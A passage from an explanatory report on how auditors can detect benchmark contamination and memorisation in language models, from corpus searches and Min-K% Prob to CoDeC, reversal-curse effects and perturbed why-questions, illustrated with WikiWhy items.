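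Li and colleagues found that exact matching missed cases in their own searches and switched to METEOR, a measure designed for judging translations. It matches individual words, accepts different forms of the same word, and penalises changes in word order. They joined each question to its answer, compared the result with stretches of web text up to twice as long, and counted a recall score above 0.75 as contamination. The question and answer in the Chbosky item have 29 words in total, and 22 of them have a match in the 58-word stretch of the passage that ends with "similarity to Perks". That share, 0.76, is just over the threshold, but the penalty for order would probably bring it below, so even this fairly tolerant measure could miss the item.

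### Finding the question, the answer or both

Contamination is less serious when a web page contains a benchmark question but not its answer. Li and colleagues therefore count the two cases separately, as input-only and input-and-label contamination. They checked six multiple-choice benchmarks by searching the web for each item and then looking up the matching pages in Common Crawl's index. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they found 4,077 contaminated items out of 13,987, and in 3,399 of these the page also contained the answer. However, their search strings included the correct answer, which may have favoured pages that contained both the question and the answer.

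Xu and colleagues had a language model sort their dirty items in a similar way. The columns add up to slightly less than 100%.

| What the corpus contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and answer in the benchmark's format | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, with the answer in ordinary prose | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
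| A chance match with unrelated text | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The Wikipedia sentence about Chbosky fits none of these rows because it doesn't contain the question. It gives both the effect and the cause, so it has the content of the input and the label, but not the form of either.

An auditor should look instead for documents that mention the effect and the cause close together. Infini-gram mini cannot efficiently find documents that contain two separate strings. The original infini-gram can, but its index is about six times the size of the corpus. With infini-gram mini's smaller index, an auditor could search for a rare string from the effect, such as "Chbosky", retrieve the documents and check each for the cause. The search is case-sensitive, so the auditor would need to repeat it with other spellings.

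Some documents will mention that Chbosky turned down the film but omit the reason, so they don't give a model the answer. Others will give the reason in ordinary prose, as Wikipedia does. A copy of WikiWhy would be annotation contamination. The auditor should count the documents of each kind, because a reason that many pages repeat is easier to memorise than one that appears once.

### What GPT-3's overlap analysis could detect

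OpenAI's researchers published an early large-scale check of this kind with GPT-3 in 2020. They had tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left much of it in place and retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the remaining overlap. For most benchmarks, they marked an item as dirty if it shared a run of 8 to 13 words with any training document, using longer runs for benchmarks with longer items.

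The highest rates came from three reading-comprehension benchmarks: 7,315 of 7,353 items in QuAC, 11,136 of 11,873 in SQuAD2 and 8,898 of 9,536 in DROP. For these benchmarks, the researchers found source passages but no question-answer pairs, and concluded that GPT-3 had gained only background information.

By contrast, the researchers marked only 52 of the 3,610 items in Natural Questions as dirty, although its answers are also in Wikipedia. The rate was low because each item consists of a short question and a shorter answer, with no passage to match. But GPT-3 answered these questions closed-book after training on Wikipedia, so recall could help it much more here than in DROP, which supplies the passage. The figures are therefore an almost backwards guide to where recall might matter. WikiWhy could have had a high or a low rate, depending on whether the researchers included its passages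 in the search.

In a closed-book test, background information can include the answers themselves. SQuAD's answers are spans of its passages, so a model that had memorised a passage would also have memorised its answers, along with many other facts. A sentence containing "because" is a more extreme case, since it holds little besides the effect and the answer.

Question-answering researchers used this long before GPT-3. *A Survey on Why-Type Question Answering Systems* describes a 2012 method for Japanese that looked for phrases such as "because" and "as a result". It matched the effect in the sentence to the question and took the cause as a candidate answer. If a simple program can convert text into an answer this way, the text contains the answer as well as background information.

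Experiments on machine translation suggest that contamination raises scores more when a model is trained on both halves of an item together. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) first dropped any test items that already overlapped with their training data. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with and without the remaining test items in the training data, and varied the form in which those items appeared. Training the larger model on each sentence with its translation raised its score by up to 30 points on BLEU's 100-point scale. Training on only the originals or only the translations had smaller and less consistent effects. The gains from pairs were mostly specific to the contaminated test set, where they were up to 26 points larger than on a newer, uncontaminated one.

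These results fit what OpenAI's researchers found in their German translation test, where a quarter of the items overlapped with the training data but none of the matches they inspected included a translation. Such matches probably did little to raise GPT-3's score. A Wikipedia sentence that gives both an effect and its cause is more like a translation pair. But Kocyigit and colleagues presented their pairs in the same format as the test, and Wikipedia does not present its explanations as questions and answers, so a model might gain less from the Chbosky sentence than from a copy of the WikiWhy item.

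## Testing whether a model remembers the source text

Searching the training data can show that it contains Wikipedia's sentence about Stephen Chbosky, but not that the model remembers the sentence. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text mixed with benchmark questions. They checked how well a detection test could tell those questions from similar ones they had left out. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the test ranked a question the model had trained on above one it hadn't 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used a learning rate one-tenth as high, so that each example changed the model less, the figure fell to 64%. The model's average accuracy advantage on questions it had trained on also shrank, from 11 percentage points to 4.

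An auditor therefore has to test the model itself. Some tests need only its written answers, but others need the probability it gives each token, which developers of closed models often withhold.

### Continuing a passage

The simplest test is to give the model the beginning of a text and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive ending word for word, it almost certainly saw that text in training. For *FictionalQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events and asked the models for the last 50 tokens of each document. The models could reproduce almost none of the endings before training but learned them after repeated passes through the documents. On similar documents held back from training, their success rate stayed near zero.

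A model's failure to continue a text is much weaker evidence than success. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets. They then gave the models the first 40–70% of each of 100 of those items and counted exact and near-exact continuations. No model completed more than one item in 100, yet the models recognised most of the same items in a different test. Filters against reproducing copyrighted text may account for some of the failures.

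With a why-question, the auditor can cut the passage just before the answer. If the Chbosky passage stops at "because of its", the model has to supply the reason, which is almost the same task as answering the benchmark question. But "similarity to Perks" is short enough to guess. Asking for the next sentence as well would make a lucky guess less likely, but the test would also miss more of what the model remembers.

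### A quiz with altered copies

In Golchin and Surdeanu's test, the model has to recognise a text rather than reproduce it. Each question has five options: the original text, three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". The copies keep the original's meaning, so a model that consistently picks the original is presumably recognising its wording.

Models also favour some answer positions over others. To measure this, Golchin and Surdeanu first ran the quiz with four altered copies and no original. On 100 items from AG News, a collection of news stories, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. They then put the original in turn in each position that the model had chosen less often than chance. GPT-4 picked it 88 times in position B, 80 in C and 75 in D.

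The highest of these results is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of originals the model picked, and *p*ₑ is how often it picked the same position when no original was there. GPT-4 never chose B in the first quiz, so *p*ₑ is zero and both estimates are 88%.

The models that Golchin and Surdeanu had trained themselves provide a check, because the true share of trained items is known. These are the upper estimates for MeetingBank, a dataset of council meetings, and AuTexTification, a dataset for detecting machine-written text:

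| Quiz items the model had trained on | GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | Llama 2, MeetingBank | Llama 2, AuTexTification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 70% | 85% | 74% |
| 50% | 49% | 48% | 48% | 47% |
| 0% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, the quiz gave a good estimate for the AuTexTification dataset but got many individual items wrong. GPT-3.5 picked 48 originals, but the published precision and recall imply that only 35 came from the 50 items it had trained on. The other 13 came from the 50 it had not trained on, which nearly offset the 15 trained items it missed. An auditor should not use the quiz to decide which WikiWhy answers a model remembers.

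A model might also prefer the original because text with swapped-in synonyms reads awkwardly. The low figures in the bottom row suggest this was a minor problem for these datasets. To audit WikiWhy, the auditor would build the quiz from the Wikipedia passages to test for source contamination, or from the questions and answers to test for annotation contamination.

### Min-K% Prob

Shi and colleagues developed a test called Min-K% Prob, which uses token probabilities. Their hypothesis is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a familiar text contains fewer of them. The test takes the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

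Min-K% Prob(*x*) = (1 ÷ *E*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the selected tokens, and *E* is the number of them. Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. In a small trial, *k* = 20 worked best.

Suppose a model splits part of the Chbosky sentence into ten tokens. The probabilities below are invented to show how the same model might score the text with and without a memory of it.

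| Token | Remembered | Not remembered |
|---|---|---|
| turned | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| down | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| because | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| of | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| its | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| similarity | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Perks | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| full stop | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Twenty per cent of ten tokens is two, and the two least likely tokens in both columns are "similarity" and "Perks". With natural logarithms, the remembered text scores (−1.61 − 1.39) ÷ 2 = −1.50, and the other column scores (−4.61 − 3.91) ÷ 2 = −4.26. Averaging all ten tokens would give −0.74 and −1.30, a much smaller gap, because the easy words have about the same probabilities in both columns.

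A higher score (closer to zero) therefore suggests that the model has seen the text. Shi and colleagues' formula and diagram use this direction, but the algorithm in their appendix adds up negative logarithms, so a high score there means "unseen". *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which used the test on the CausalProbe-2024 benchmark, combines the formula above with the appendix's rule, so following it as printed would reverse the verdicts. An auditor can check the direction by scoring a text that the model certainly knows, such as the opening of a famous novel.

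Even in the right direction, the test is fairly weak. Shi and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia articles about events, half created before 2017 and half about events from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have seen. On average, a seen article outscored an unseen one 72% of the time. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen articles, the test caught only 22% of the seen ones. This success may partly reflect differences in subject matter between the older and newer articles.

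Shi and colleagues got better results with longer texts, probably because they contain more for a model to memorise. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a less regular pattern across five models. The test's average was 62.3% on the shortest texts and 58.2% on the longest, and paraphrasing the texts lowered these averages to 58.1% and 54.9%. In WikiWhy, the reference answer about Chbosky is so short, at 14 words, that its score would depend on three or four tokens, and one unusual name could decide it.

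Word choice can also mislead the test. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text as training data if it consists of common words. An answer such as "lack of funds" might score high for any model, while a rare surname could lower the score of a passage the model was trained on many times. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts for the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which closed models do not provide. It was not consistently better in the 2026 comparison either, scoring 59.4% on the shortest texts and 60.2% on the longest.

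### How added context changes confidence

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, test a whole dataset with a method called CoDeC. For each item, they calculate the average log-probability the model gives its tokens. They then put another item from the same dataset in front and calculate the average again, counting only the tokens of the original item:

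Δ(*x*) = average log-probability with the added item − average log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative, meaning the added item made the model less confident. An added item usually makes the model more confident on an unfamiliar dataset because it shows the style and format, but on a memorised dataset it offers little new information and may disrupt the memorised sequence.

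CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly across 13 models, scoring 99.9% on the same ranking measure, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. About 100 items are enough for a stable result. Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, especially if their items are so varied that the added item is effectively random noise. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

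Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for two mathematics benchmarks in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. Qwen3-4B had CoDeC scores of 28.2% on GSM8K and 45.9% on MATH. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates both benchmarks, scored 1.3% and 14.9%. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that recall could solve much of the MATH test set. The comparison suggests that Qwen3-4B was trained on this material or something like it, but a CoDeC score is the share of items on which a model's confidence falls, not the share it can answer from memory.

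CoDeC also responds to related data. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some questions from MMLU, its CoDeC score rose sharply on MMLU questions it had not seen. A result on WikiWhy's source passages could therefore be hard to interpret, even if the model remembered few of the sentences, because nearly every model has learned Wikipedia's style and the passages cover many topics. CoDeC seems better suited to checking whether a model was trained on WikiWhy's questions and answers, which have a more distinctive format.

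### Remembering the passage or the fact

A model can remember why Chbosky turned the film down without remembering Wikipedia's wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish verbatim memorisation, which is exact reproduction, from factual memorisation, which is learning the content. They also describe stylistic memorisation, in which a model learns a text's form but not its facts.

To study these separately, they had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 15 documents about each, in styles such as news stories and encyclopedia entries. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and they kept the 3,036 distinct questions it could not answer without the relevant document. They then trained other models on 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. For one third of the events, they left every document out of the training data.

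| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with four options | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about events in the training data | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Questions about events left out | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the events the model was trained on and by 12.9 on the others, so learning the particular facts accounted for almost none of the improvement. The model may have learned what names and answers in these stories tend to look like, which would help it eliminate wrong options. Some of those options were very weak. For example, "Western and Eastern" appeared as a choice in nearly a third of the questions, including some that asked for a person's name.

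A test of recall that compares answers found in the source text with other answers needs a similar set of unseen items as a control, because answers that appear word for word may be easier to pick from a list. Among the questions Llama-3.1-8B first got wrong about events it was trained on, it learned to answer 35% of those whose answers appeared in the document and 12% of the rest. For events it had never trained on, the figures were 32% and 12%, so the gap alone does not show copying.

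Memorising a text verbatim did not guarantee that a model could use the information in it either. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained models on the structured outlines from which GPT-4o had written the documents. These models memorised most of the outlines but improved less on the questions than models trained on the more varied documents. A model might continue the Chbosky passage but still fail the benchmark question, or answer the question despite failing every test of the passage.

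Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on which name the question uses. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from alternative names to the right article. It contains 14,672 facts and 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name. In one example, Pythia-12B correctly answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but answered "actor" when asked for the occupation of Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms.

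In a pilot with 14,489 pairs of questions, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly in 23.7% of pairs. The published counts imply that, of the facts it got right under the article's title, it got about 40% wrong under the other name. In the main experiment, 13 models handled small spelling changes well, but did less well with aliases and especially initialisms. Nishida and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with how often the training data mentioned a person or thing under any name, even after they accounted for how common the particular name was, so memory of a fact is partly shared between names.

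These questions were about simple facts, such as occupations and birthplaces, but the result should make an auditor cautious about a single failed question. A model might recall the reason when asked with the shorter names in Wikipedia's passage, but not with the full names in WikiWhy's question. Asking the question under several names would give the model more chances to recall the reason. However, a change in accuracy between names would not prove recall, because inference also depends on identifying who or what the question is about.

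### Facts learned in one order

A model's recall also depends on the order of information in the training sentence. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which Toroghi and colleagues cite, Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training sentences put the name first, GPT-3 gave the right description for 50.0% of names but the right name for 0.0% of descriptions. When the description came first, it gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for 0.1% of names. In the reverse direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

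"The Reversal Curse" also reports a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

If the effect applies to causes, recall should depend on the direction of the question as well as the order of the source sentence:

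| Sentence in the source | "Why *E*?" | "What did *C* cause?" |
|---|---|---|
| "*E* because *C*" | Same order as the source, so recall is possible | Reverse order, so recall will probably fail |
| "*C* resulted in *E*" | Reverse order, so recall will probably fail | Same order as the source, so recall is possible |

The Chbosky sentence gives his decision first and the reason second, and the benchmark question follows the same order by stating the decision and asking for the reason. A model that remembers only this sentence might answer correctly but fail when asked what the similarity between the two films led Chbosky to do. An auditor should record which clause comes first in the source, since the keyword alone doesn't show this. A writer can also begin with "Because of its similarity to *Perks*".

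One experiment by Berglund and colleagues used longer pieces of text than names and descriptions. They trained Llama models on instructions for answering specific questions, with either the question or the answer stated first. Accuracy was above 80% when the question came first and below 7% when the answer did. They did not test causal sentences, but this result makes it more plausible that the effect extends to whole clauses.

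*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. Adding reversed text to the training data, with names left intact, reduced the problem. The type of training matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. A revised training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. A newer model might therefore recall causes in either order, so equal accuracy in both directions would not rule out recall.

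Lower accuracy on reversed questions would not prove recall either, because a reversed question can be less specific than the original. "What did a lack of funds cause?" has many correct answers, while "Why did New York City keep deferring the Second Avenue Subway?" has only a few. Adding names and dates to the reversed question makes the comparison fairer but also gives the model more cues to the source sentence.

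An auditor can separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the questions by also asking both versions with the passage in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. If a model answers both versions equally well with the passage but does much better on "Why *E*?" without it, the difference probably comes from how the model stored the fact.

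## Altering questions so that a remembered answer fails

A model may have memorized a source sentence without using it to answer a question. Perturbation tests check whether the model uses it. The auditor changes the question so that the old answer is wrong but the new one can still be inferred, then compares the model's accuracy on the original and changed versions.

According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), if a small edit changes a question's meaning, a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons will give a new one. It adds that if the edit changes only the wording, reasoning should still work but memory may fail. This failure is most likely when the model has memorised the text verbatim, because verbatim memorisation usually survives only small changes in wording (*Measuring AI Reasoning*,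 2026). A model that remembers the fact itself may still answer correctly.

An auditor can change a why-question in four ways:

| Change | Correct answer | Sign of recall | Other possible causes of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Stays the same | The model fails on the new wording | The new wording is less clear, or the scoring has changed |
| Swap the names | Same reason, new names | The model gives details of the original case | Unfamiliar names are harder to follow, or the model loses useful background knowledge |
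| Change a fact | A new reason | The model gives the original reason | The new fact seems implausible |
| Reverse the effect | A reason for the opposite outcome | The model gives the original reason | The question has a false premise, or the opposite is harder to explain |

Every change except rewording normally requires a passage in the prompt, because a question about why an invented director turned down an invented film can't be answered without one. The passage should give the facts needed to infer the reason without stating it, so that the model can't just look up the answer.

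### Knights and knaves

Logic puzzles suit this method because a program can calculate the correct answer after each change. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each character makes a statement, and the model has to work out who is which.

Let *B*ᵢ be true if person *i* is a knight, and let *S*ᵢ be that person's statement. Knights' statements are true and knaves' are false, so a solution must satisfy:

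(*B*₁ ⇔ *S*₁) ∧ (*B*₂ ⇔ *S*₂) ∧ … ∧ (*B*ₙ ⇔ *S*ₙ)

A program builds random statements by joining simple claims, such as "Jacob is a knave", with words such as "and", "or" and "if". It then tries every combination of knights and knaves, keeps only the puzzles with exactly one solution, and uses templates to turn them into English.

In one puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." The solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver's statement is changed to "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight," both are knights, and a model that repeats the old solution gets Jacob wrong.

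Xie and colleagues changed either a whole statement or, as here, one claim within a statement, and required the new solution to differ from the old one. They also made changes that didn't affect the logic, such as using rare names, reordering the statements or replacing knights and knaves with angels and devils. In a harder test, they told the model that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

Their memorisation score combines accuracy with consistency:

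LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

Acc is the share of original puzzles that the model solves. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. The score is Acc × (1 − CR). If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change, CR is 0.44 and the score is 0.90 × 0.56, or about 0.50. A low score can mean that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so the score needs to be read alongside Acc.

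Unreliable reasoning can also raise the score. If a model had no memory of the puzzles and got a random half of them right both before and after the change, it would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Random errors can't produce a higher score if the two versions are equally hard.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with two to eight people, using up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Memorisation scores reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles, too high to be explained by random errors alone, and were generally lower on puzzles left out of training. Changing the logic produced higher scores than changing the wording, so the models had not simply stored exact strings of text. Llama3-8B's score was highest, about 80%, when the puzzles were changed so that knights lied. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept treating knights as honest. If so, the highest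 score partly measures an association with the word "knight" rather than memory of particular puzzles.

The models also got better at reasoning as they memorised. As training went on, Llama3-8B failed the altered versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved, even though its memorisation score rose. The score can rise while that share falls because it also depends on how many of the original puzzles the model solves. For example, a model that solves 20% of the puzzles and fails 80% of those once they are altered scores 16%, while a model that solves all of them and then fails half scores 50%.

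GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles at first. After training on 10,000 of them with answers but no worked steps, it solved 52% of unseen ones, which it could not have done by repeating stored answers. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer contained at least one mistake, perhaps because the rest of each answer was often correct. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all its training answers were wrong.

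The main lesson for why-questions is that a model can both memorise and reason on the same task, so proof that it remembers some WikiWhy answers would not prove that it can't infer others. The 50% figure doesn't apply to why-questions, because the models trained repeatedly on puzzles and solutions in the format of the test, which is closer to annotation contamination than to reading Wikipedia. A puzzle also contains everything needed to solve it, and a program guarantees that the altered puzzle's answer is correct. When an auditor changes a why-question, a person has to decide what the right reason now is and whether it is as easy to find as the original one.

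### Rewording without changing the answer

Rewording is the simplest change to a why-question, but the results are hard to interpret. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the validation set of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark in which a model chooses between two ways to fill a blank. All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the new wording. Accuracy for the largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%.

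Memorisation seems to explain little of this drop. The Pile, a public training corpus, contained none of the validation items, yet the accuracy of the largest Pythia model trained on it fell from 63% to 52%. Accuracy also usually fell on items from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are not public. Gevers and colleagues concluded that memorisation had a minimal effect on WinoGrande scores.

A difference in scoring may explain some of the fall. For the original sentences, the researchers filled the blank with each option and compared the probabilities of the words after it. In the reworded sentences the blank came last, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. Some rewordings were also flawed. In a sample of 100, all three annotators accepted only 85.

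A comparison with an older benchmark gives better evidence of memory. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests similar skills, such as working out what "it" refers to when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big". Its items are common online, and one public training corpus contains 58% of them. Rewording a sample of this benchmark lowered the ten models' average accuracy by about 24 percentage points, compared with about 9 on each of the two WinoGrande sets. The change in scoring applied to all three, so it doesn't easily explain the extra 15 points. Still, the older benchmark was easier in its original form, and the sample had only 100 items.

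An auditor of WikiWhy could reword its questions, along with equally hard questions from text the model has never seen, and compare how much accuracy drops on each set. The drop on the unseen questions would show how much rewording affects accuracy when the model has no memory of the answers.

Newer models are also sensitive to small changes. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 95% to 79% on 100 items from PIQA, a test of physical common sense. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that adding an irrelevant detail to graduate economics problems lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the models reasoned by default. The study treats adding such details as a way to distinguish recalling a familiar pattern from working out an answer. But a distracting detail could also mislead a model that had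 never seen the problem.

### Swapping the names

Changing the names in a story removes some of the cues to its source. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, replaced characters' names in six benchmarks based on television shows, films and novels. In tests of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, accuracy fell by up to 45.2%. The swap changed people's accuracy on the same items by no more than 2.2 percentage points, so it had not made the questions much harder for them.

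Jiang and Ferraro also asked the models to name the work each passage came from. Replacing English names with Chinese ones made the source hardest to identify. An auditor could ask the model which Wikipedia article a changed passage came from, to check that the new names hide the source.

Knowing the characters' personalities and relationships helps a model guess who is speaking in a television script. Replacing the names removes access to that knowledge as well as to any memory of the script, so the large drops aren't all due to lost recall.

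A more recent study, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a test of WikiWhy. The researchers collected 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten new versions of every document by replacing the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. Rules kept each version consistent, so the numbers of dead and injured, for example, still added up to the total. The models were given the document along with the questions, whether it was the original or an altered version.

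All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the new details, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. They fell by 7.4 to 15.7 points on inference questions, which need reasoning other than arithmetic or working with dates and are the nearest equivalent to why-questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, had the highest overall accuracy but fell by 9.6 points on inference questions.

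Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to the changed reasoning questions matched the original fact. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions whose changed answers the document stated outright, so unfamiliar names may make a text harder to use even when no reasoning is needed.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models, but that direct recall of answers is not the main cause of their errors. This conclusion is reasonable for the changed documents but less well supported for the originals, because a document with entirely new names is unlikely to prompt a model to recall the old answer. The model could have recalled an answer on the original and then failed on the new version.

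Their partial replacements support this concern. Accuracy was lower when they changed half the details than when they changed all of them. The remaining familiar names probably triggered recall of facts that conflicted with the new text. An auditor who wants to catch a model using a remembered answer should therefore keep the names and change the facts.

Extra reasoning did not remove the gap between original and invented documents. With GPT-OSS-20B, the gap across all questions was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort, though the differences between settings were not statistically significant.

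### Changing the facts or the effect

When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may answer from its training instead of the passage. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* with short stories built from chains of causes, such as fatigue causing accidents and accidents causing injuries. They took the chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims extracted from Wikipedia and other web pages.

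For each pair of events, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it would be unusual for one to cause the other. It labeled about 5% of the relations unusual, such as a chain from streambank erosion to higher prices. The researchers then compared stories with and without such relations. GPT-4o wrote some of the stories, and others used the original sentences from the web.

| GPT-4o's accuracy | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Writing out the causal chain |
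|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written stories, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written stories, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Stories from web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Stories from web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

In the last column, GPT-4o wrote out the whole chain of events, and the researchers read the answer from the chain. Accuracy stayed high even when the story was surprising, so GPT-4o had identified the order of events correctly. In a separate experiment with invented stories, most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-4o both the chain and the story and asked again.

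GPT-4o also did worse when a story mentioned effects before their causes, apparently because it treated events mentioned earlier as causes of those mentioned later. An auditor who changes a fact should therefore keep the story's events in the same order.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Yamin and colleagues assume that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A model could follow every step of a story about erosion and still not conclude that erosion causes higher prices. If asked directly, it would answer no and be marked wrong, but it would be marked right if it wrote out the chain.

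The results show GPT-4o relying on general expectations rather than recalling a sentence. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found a similar problem in questions about policy studies. Models did poorly when the finding was counter-intuitive, and a study's citation count did not predict their accuracy. They were right only 39% of the time about a famous experiment on fining parents who collected their children late from daycare. If they had been recalling the results, they should have done better on such a well-known study.

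Changing a fact also adds a step to the task. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) points out that a model must first recognise that the situation has changed and then reason within the new one. It can fail at either step, so a drop in accuracy does not show which step caused it.

Reversing the effect means asking why the opposite happened, for example why Stephen Chbosky agreed to direct *The Fault in Our Stars*, which he in fact declined. This differs from the test for the reversal curse, which asks what a cause led to. Without a passage, the question has a false premise. If a model answers that he turned the film down because it was too similar to *Perks*, it has recalled the real event and perhaps the reason. If it makes up a reason for him to agree, it may have no memory of the event, or it may have accepted the false premise anyway.

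Adding a passage that makes the opposite true gives the question a correct answer, and the remembered reason no longer fits. The question can be hard even for a model that hasn't memorized the original, because the reversed situation may be less natural. The puzzles with lying knights had the same problem.

### Three variants of one question

One WikiWhy question asks, "Why did thousands of people evacuate from Northeastern China?" The reference answer is flooding caused by Typhoon Bolaven, which Toroghi and colleagues print as "Bovalen". A model might guess flooding without having seen the source, but it is unlikely to guess the typhoon's name.

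Rewording leaves the answer unchanged, so the variants below use the other three changes. The passages are invented.

| Variant | Passage and question | Answer from recall | Answer from inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Typhoon Maruin struck Velland. Overnight, rivers burst their banks in Orsal province. By morning, thousands of people had left. Why did thousands of people evacuate from Orsal? | Flooding caused by Typhoon Bolaven, or no answer | Flooding caused by Typhoon Maruin |
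| Changed fact | Typhoon Bolaven weakened at sea and brought little rain to northeastern China. That day, a chemical plant there began leaking chlorine. Thousands of people left. Why did they evacuate? | Flooding caused by Typhoon Bolaven | The chlorine leak |
| Reversed effect | Typhoon Bolaven brought heavy rain to northeastern China. Engineers had just raised the river embankments, and the water stayed below the top. Nobody left. Why did nobody evacuate? | Flooding caused by Typhoon Bolaven | The higher embankments prevented a flood |

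*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) criticises earlier tests for reporting how much accuracy fell but not how the models failed. An auditor can show how a model failed by sorting its answers into those that give the new correct reason, those that give the original reason, and all others. For example, "a drill" is a wrong answer to the chlorine question, but it isn't evidence of recall.

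Giving the original reason does not prove that a model remembers the event. It might blame flooding for the chlorine evacuation because typhoons often cause floods. The auditor can test this by asking the same question about an invented typhoon and place. If the model blames flooding just as often, the mistake probably comes from a general expectation. If it does so much more often with the real names, memory of the real event is a better explanation.

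These variants show whether a remembered answer overrides a passage, but they do not measure how much recall inflates a closed-book score. A model could follow all three passages and still have answered the original question from memory, because that question came with no passage to contradict the remembered answer.

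## Comparing questions from before and after the training cutoff

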